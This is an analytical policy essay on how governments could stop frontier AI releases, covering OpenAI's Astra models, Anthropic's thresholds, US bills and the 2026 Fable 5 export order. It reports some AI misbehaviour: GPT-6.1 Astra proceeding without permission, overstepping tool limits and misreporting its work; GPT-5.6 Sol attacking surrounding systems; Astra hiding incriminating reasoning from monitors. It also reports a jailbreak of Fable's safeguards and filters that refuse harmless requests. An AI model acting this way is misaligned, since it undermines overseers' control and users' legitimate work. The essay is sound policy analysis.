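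OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. It also successfully attacked a browser and combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

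The results are impressive, but whether they amount to "many" critical systems is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

OpenAI nevertheless released Astra two days later, after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it in the following days.

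The case for releasing Astra rested on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts aimed at hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters check requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a difficult assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power.

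These measures hinder some legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Critics thought the evidence was too weak to justify releasing Astra. Transformer described it as a model with dangerous hacking abilities that researchers could neither understand nor confidently control. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the reasoning it displays and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This weakens monitoring, one of the safeguards behind the decision to release Astra. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its published results that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

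The decision was defensible, because OpenAI restricted the abilities that led to the Critical rating and didn't publish the weights. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra's safeguards were good enough and had a financial stake in the answer. It had also been rewriting the framework two weeks before the announcement. Outside testers contributed evidence but had no power to block the decision.

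### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the problem was how the model behaved in tests, not simply its greater power. It sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done.

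OpenAI had to make GPT-6.1 Astra persistent enough to be useful on hard tasks without letting it ignore limits on what it was allowed to do. The model was less "lazy" than earlier ones. However, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

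A threshold based only on hacking or biology scores would not have caught GPT-6 Astra's successor, which failed because of how it behaved. Astra itself reached the Critical level and went on sale. A government with the power to block releases would need to judge conduct as well as capability, and conduct is harder to put into a rule. Jain didn't give a figure for the standard the successor missed, so outsiders can't tell how close it came or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next model.

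### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help making new ones. In November 2026, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's published assessment, quotes some of the evidence. In a trial with specialists, 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another scenario. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at finding literature and analysing data, but poor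 at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

The evidence suggests that Mythos 5.2 saves experts a lot of time but doesn't yet supply the judgement they would need for a new weapon. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed it. If 15 working days is acceptable, it isn't clear whether 30 would be, or whether a feasibility score of 5 would be enough to change the decision. Each model does a little better than the last, and he doubted this method would catch the first one that is too dangerous to release.

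Mowshowitz disputed a separate decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close in capability.

Anthropic revised its thresholds for new weapons and automated research in its August *Risk Report*. Revising thresholds can be sensible, because early ones rest on guesses that later evidence may correct. But a company that can change a threshold shortly before testing a model against it has less reason to fear the result. A government could let developers propose new thresholds at any time but judge each model by those in force when its training began, unless the new ones are stricter.

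## Giving a government the legal power to stop a release

An official who decides a model is too dangerous can do little about it without legal power over the developer. The table lists the five main kinds of power, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Who acts first | How fast it can stop a release | What the developer can contest | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The developer, by offering the model | Only if the developer agrees | Everything, because it can refuse | The release goes ahead |
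| Penalties after release | The enforcer, after a violation | It can't, though the threat may deter | The violation and the fine | The release goes ahead and nobody pays |
| Court order | The agency, by suing | Once a judge agrees, usually in days or weeks | The evidence, normally before the order | The release goes ahead |
| Temporary agency order | The agency, by issuing it | The same day | The order, usually after it takes effect | The release goes ahead |
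| Licence | The developer, by applying | The bar exists from the start | A refusal or a delay | The release waits, unless the law sets a deadline |

A licence requirement is the only power that prevents a model's release when the agency is too slow, too short of staff or too unsure to act.

### Voluntary access

On paper, the United States government relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government a covered frontier model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

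The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, even if the public gets it later. If Alder planned to give its model to makers of hospital software on 1 June and to everyone else on 1 September, the government's early access could begin on 2 May at the earliest. The order doesn't specify when the period would fall if a developer released a model straight to the public.

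Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban, because it limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to suspend Fable 5. Section 5 also rules out any new rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced couldn't sue under section 3(c) alone.

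A month before the order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the president probably lacked the authority to make developers submit models for testing. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies in an emergency. It lets the president give defence contracts priority, subsidise the production of critical goods and gather information from industry. Ball and Frazier thought that none of these powers neatly covered forcing a company to hand over a model.

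Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary test instead, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would run two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model threatened hospitals or local governments, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help them prepare. Using the fund would require a finding that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier expected developers to cooperate because none would want to be blamed for an attack after skipping the test, and because cooperation might prevent a compulsory system.

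Those incentives are probably enough for most releases, but they are weakest for a company that is losing the race or expects its model to fail. Ball and Frazier's legal argument also has a gap, because their shortlist of possible laws left out export controls. The government used them to block a model the following month, even though it lacked the power to compel tests.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary too. CNA (2026) reported that the companies and the administration agreed on 3 December on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models' alignment. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date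 to review compliance. Companies may learn more about their own models from these steps, but none of the steps lets the government delay a release.

OpenAI's rival proposal, a blueprint for a federal framework published in June, also gives its evaluator no power to block a release (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By contrast, OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An evaluator without a veto is hard to misuse for political ends, and developers may be more candid with it. But the decision to release then stays with the company that wants to sell the model, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

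### Penalties after release

Fines leave the release decision with the developer but make a bad decision more expensive. American states have mostly relied on fines. According to Tam's *United States*, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

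None of the three makes a developer wait for the state's approval. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, for instance when a large developer fails to publish a safety framework or to follow it. A developer might be able to publish an alarming assessment and release the model anyway without breaking any rule, if its own framework allowed this.

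A purely self-interested company would obey only if the chance of a fine, multiplied by its size, exceeded what the company gained by breaking the law. Suppose that holding back Alder 4 would cost Alder $500 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter Alder even if it were certain. The maximum fine for most large developers under the EU's AI Act is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million if Alder's turnover were $20 billion. Alder would still profit from releasing the model unless the chance of the full fine was above 83 percent.

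Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* therefore calls for penalties that are tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Even these penalties are limited by what a company can pay, and they can't undo the release of open weights.

California may soon go further. In November Governor Gavin Newsom announced a draft law that would let the state order an emergency shutdown, and asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. The power would apply when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer "cannot or will not contain it", according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The second condition would make the power a last resort, since a developer with a believable plan to contain the danger could probably avoid an order.

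### A court order

If an agency has to ask a judge to stop a release, someone outside the executive branch examines the evidence before the developer loses anything. Anthropic included this among the options in its June framework. An agency would review the developer's published safety documents and the report of an independent evaluator, and could act on four violations:

- The developer hasn't completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
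- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic also suggested ways to restrain the agency, which might have to sue for any remedy, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. In an emergency, a remedy could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

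This would work well against a developer that skipped its evaluation or hired an evaluator that wasn't independent, but badly when an honest evaluation was wrong. If government testers found that Alder 4 could break into hospital networks and Alder's evaluator had missed it, an agency bound by the last restriction would have no grounds to act. The first dangerous model might also already be public, because developers would publish the main document on a new model when they deployed it, and the ban would cover later models.

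Anthropic later gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require a court order to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek the order, from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework, would not be a ground for blocking a model.

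American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours, normally for up to 14 days at first. The bigger problem is evidence, because a judge would have to choose between conflicting technical tests, and an agency with suggestive but incomplete evidence might not sue at all. For a model with open weights, a week's delay in court could make an order useless, because people could copy the weights before the judge ruled.

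Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes independent testing and government authority to block models found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The outline also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

### A temporary order from an agency

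An agency that can issue its own order doesn't have to persuade anyone first. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, shows how lawmakers might limit such a power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The largest developers hire a private auditor, called an independent verification organisation, that the Commerce Department has licensed. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
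2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

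Each order must state the conditions that would end it. If the Secretary stopped Alder 4 on 1 March and issued a final order when the provisional one ran out, the model could be held back for 135 days, until mid-July, before the Secretary needed a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The Secretary could also stop a developer from developing a model or using it internally, which matters if the danger is that the model could be stolen or escape.

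The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised use of other laws, but it would leave a gap if courts read "imminent" strictly, because a test can show what a model can do but not that someone is about to use it for an attack. The Secretary could argue that a launch planned for next week makes the danger imminent, though the developer would surely dispute that.

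Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, instead criticizes the bill for not requiring anyone to decide before a launch whether the model should be released. The bill requires audits and allows emergency orders, but if the auditor raises no alarm and the Secretary is too busy to intervene, the model is released without anyone in government having judged it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another bipartisan House bill, is better suited to emergencies after release. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a developer reported an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to others. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked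 Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that attack, because it happened during a test and one of the models involved was unreleased.

The EU already has a legal power to stop a release. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with them up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

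Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The developer can also respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. These steps give developers a good chance to contest a decision, but they set no deadline for reaching one. The main remedies also apply to models on the European market. If the Commission declines to apply its rules to models still in testing, as one official indicated, it could withdraw a dangerous model quickly only if it had begun its enquiries before the launch.

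### A licence before release

Under a licensing system, a developer must get official permission before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require this for advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They consider the bill, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, comes close to requiring a licence. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the current bills but note that the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, while most of the other measures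 would take effect only after 18 months.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, falls between a licence and a deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

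Allowing release by default when a review isn't finished in time caps the delay at about two months, which answers much of the complaint about slow regulators. But if the agency has too few testers, some models will be released before their reviews are complete. If five developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA could review only three, two could reach the public without a completed review. Blocking release until the review is finished would make those two developers wait, possibly for months, because of a shortage they didn't cause. A fair compromise might be release by default for hosted models, which the government can still restrict later, and a longer wait for open-weight models.

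Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a weaker condition in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and give officials the information they asked for, but the system would not have to pass the tests. Developers that didn't take part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill hasn't become law.

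China has a system resembling a licence. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company completes both before it opens such a service to the public, so officials can delay a launch by not acting. The rules don't apply to models that companies develop but don't offer to the public, and the checks focus on illegal and politically sensitive content. China's system shows that a state can review AI services before launch while its companies remain competitive. It provides little evidence about reviewing models for hacking or biological weapons risks, and it shows how a government can use the power to block releases for censorship.

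Sexton argues that the United States should make review compulsory, because developers can leave a voluntary scheme whenever they like and the country already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Medicines are a closer match than cars, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles and regulators mostly act afterwards, through recalls. Sexton wants every decision to block a model to have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first.

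Sexton acknowledges that both possible reviewers, CAISI and private auditors, have weaknesses. CAISI could easily use classified information, but government agencies can be slow, and the White House could interfere. Private auditors would be further from politics, but they would depend on fees from the companies they judged and would find classified information harder to obtain. Sexton prefers either to the present arrangement, in which the government can already stop a model but has no settled procedure for deciding when.

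### The prospects of the federal bills

None of these American bills is law, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the incoming Democratic majorities will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*).

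If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Wiblin thinks passing a bill is achievable, but that Trump's opposition to binding rules would make an override hard unless sponsors diluted the bill. He sees signs that a kill switch might win enough votes to override a veto. A general licence therefore looks much less likely in the next two years than a narrow emergency power.

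Some proposals go further than licensing individual models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to hold a public charter and get federal approval for high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants companies to suspend advanced AI development until regulators have written safety rules, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

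A weak federal law could also protect the public less than no federal law, if it displaced stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. Trahan has since revised her bill so that more protective state laws would survive, but Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Technology companies want a single national standard, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry estimate that it would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. The estimate relies on a trade group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

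### Objections to approval before release

Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, opposes any licence. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, he argues that companies develop models in months while regulators can take years, so a model that waited even one year would be out of date before anyone could use it. He cites safety reviews of new aircraft, which last five to nine years.

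The aircraft figure illustrates the risk of giving an agency no deadline, so it is a poor basis for predicting delays under a bill with a 60-day limit. Even so, a developer that released four models a year and waited 60 days for each would have a finished model under review for 240 days of the year, although some of that time would overlap with work it had to do anyway. Limiting reviews to models substantially more capable than their predecessors would remove most of that delay.

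Castro's concern about politics is harder to answer. He argues that once companies need permission, they will compete for official favour as well as on quality, and an administration could punish a company it dislikes by delaying its products. He says the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War would have gone differently if officials could easily have blocked the company's models. Sexton shares this fear but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks the White House already has an informal veto and that a law with published criteria would make it harder to abuse.

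Both could be right, depending on how lawmakers write the law. A statute that let a Secretary block any model "in the national interest" would make favouritism easier. One that required a specific finding, treated equally capable models alike and allowed a quick appeal would probably restrain an administration more than the present arrangement does. But it would also have to close off the improvised routes, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do, or an official who lost under the new law could return to them.

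Castro also argues that a licence would burden American companies while models from other countries stayed available online. Congress can regulate foreign companies that do business in the United States, but it can't stop people from downloading weights published abroad. This objection supports short holds over long ones, but a few months' delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

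He proposes instead repairing insecure software and giving CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers. These are good ideas under any legal system, but they would help less against biological weapons, and they do not settle what happens when a developer ignores the test result.

### Model weights and free speech

Castro compares AI models to publications. The American government cannot normally require anyone to submit a publication for approval before release. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, and courts treat it with more suspicion than a punishment imposed afterwards. If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to publish one could be unconstitutional even when fines for the resulting harm would be allowed.

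The nearest precedent comes from encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. He sued. According to SAN (2026), a federal judge ruled that code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list.

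In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the remaining restrictions on publishing were unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked proper judicial safeguards. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules again before the rehearing. The case later ended on procedural grounds, so although Bernstein won in practice, AI developers have no final appellate ruling from it to rely on.

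It is also unclear whether the reasoning would extend to model weights. Bernstein's program was source code, which programmers read and use to explain ideas to each other. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sees no reason to protect their distribution automatically, though he distinguishes them from research papers and readable code. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and the panel protected source code even though it also runs machines.

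Whether an order to stop a release is constitutional may depend on what it blocks. An order that keeps Alder 4 off Alder's own servers leaves the company free to publish everything it knows about the model, while an order against publishing the weights looks more like the rule that Bernstein challenged. Open-weight developers therefore have a stronger constitutional argument than developers who host their own models, although open-weight releases are the ones a government most needs to stop in advance.

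No court has decided the question. The lawsuit over the June export-control directive concerned only what export law covers. Whatever the status of weights, the First Amendment can also stop officials from retaliating against a developer for its speech. In Anthropic's separate case against the Department of Defense, Judge Rita Lin found that the company would probably prove such retaliation, and she temporarily blocked the department's action. A developer could make the same claim against a hold that it believed was punishment for its speech.

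*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board. The censor had to go to court and prove its case, any restraint before the ruling had to be brief, and the ruling had to come promptly.

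By that standard, Anthropic's draft bill is the safest of the American proposals, because the government must persuade a judge before it can stop a release. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the standard, since its orders expire and the Secretary has to justify them, but the developer must start the challenge. A licensing system with no deadline for decisions would be the least safe, because an official could keep a model from the public indefinitely without ever refusing the licence.

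## How the United States intervened in three releases in 2026

Between April and July 2026, the United States government restricted three groups of models, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. It refused to let Anthropic share Claude Mythos Preview more widely, forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and vetted the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Only the second restriction involved a formal legal order.

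### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself gave the first warning about Mythos Preview. In April it withheld the model from the public and gave access only to selected companies and institutions, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

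Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, but the White House refused. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that the European Union had been pressing for access for its important firms and that Anthropic was willing to grant it. He doubted that the White House had any legal right to refuse, but Anthropic complied, so no court considered the question.

The refusal has a reasonable security argument, since each additional organisation with access adds another place where a spy or a careless employee could misuse the model. But it also leaves the excluded organisations to defend themselves without the model. The White House didn't publish its reasoning or say what would change its mind, so outsiders can't tell how it weighed these risks.

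Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom Mowshowitz cites, thought this refusal did little damage but set a worrying precedent, because informal decisions favour well-connected companies. The immediate damage was small mainly because Anthropic had already decided not to release the model to the public. The next dispute involved a model already in public use.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

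Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, passed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to Glasswing partners.

The launch can't have surprised the government. Federal testers, the British AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

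A warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, changed officials' minds. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Other companies gave warnings too, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

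David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both his account and the company's. It isn't clear how long Anthropic had to consider the request. Dawn reports that the administration contacted the company on Friday 12 June, the day of the order.

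At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or letting any foreign national use it, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

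Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it exposed were minor. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The eight included Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Several less capable models also found the vulnerabilities that Fable had found.

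If those results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and its comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had extracted. Someone might have adapted the method to reach more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the skills that set Mythos apart, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

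The government has a better argument in the model's capabilities than in the severity of this one bypass. Two months earlier, Anthropic itself had judged a Mythos model too dangerous for the public. Fable made a model of that class available to hundreds of millions of people, and only the safeguards kept them from using its hacking skills. Evidence of a hole in those safeguards was therefore a legitimate reason to worry, even if the first output obtained through it was harmless.

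Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That is a coherent reason for a short hold, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from companies and institutions that were using it to repair their systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Defenders could still get some help from Anthropic's other models.

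### The return of the two models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other public models had the same capability, and what would persuade him to withdraw the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A statute would normally have settled these questions beforehand.

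Mythos 5 was restored first, although it had the weaker safeguards, because officials could control who used it. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access for organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

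He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

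The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Some users complained that the returned model also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is awkward for the department, which shut down the model while the old safeguards were in place. The outcome is also hard to match to the official's stated reason for the hold, because Anthropic changed a filter but the public cannot know how much hardening the government did in those 18 days.

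### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to certain foreign military intelligence users.

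The department does this by privately sending an "is informed" letter, which can take effect immediately. It had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The provision on military intelligence concerns a limited set of countries, so it is a poor fit for an order that covers Canadians and Germans.

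There is a more basic problem. Suppose a Canadian asks Alder 4 a question from Toronto and gets an answer. Has Alder exported anything? The answer depends on what the "technology" is:

- **The weights:** they are clearly technology, but they never leave Alder's servers. A control on them would reach foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users.
- **The answers:** some might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop a cyber weapon. Most would not.
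- **Access to the running model:** export rules have not traditionally covered the use of software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't reach that far.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks a ban on all foreign access would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. The department has previously treated potential access as insufficient, and Fable users see the model's answers but never its weights.

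The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. The rules on releases inside the United States cover source code, which people can read, but not the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from that version to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make running software a controlled release, it's hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make using it one.

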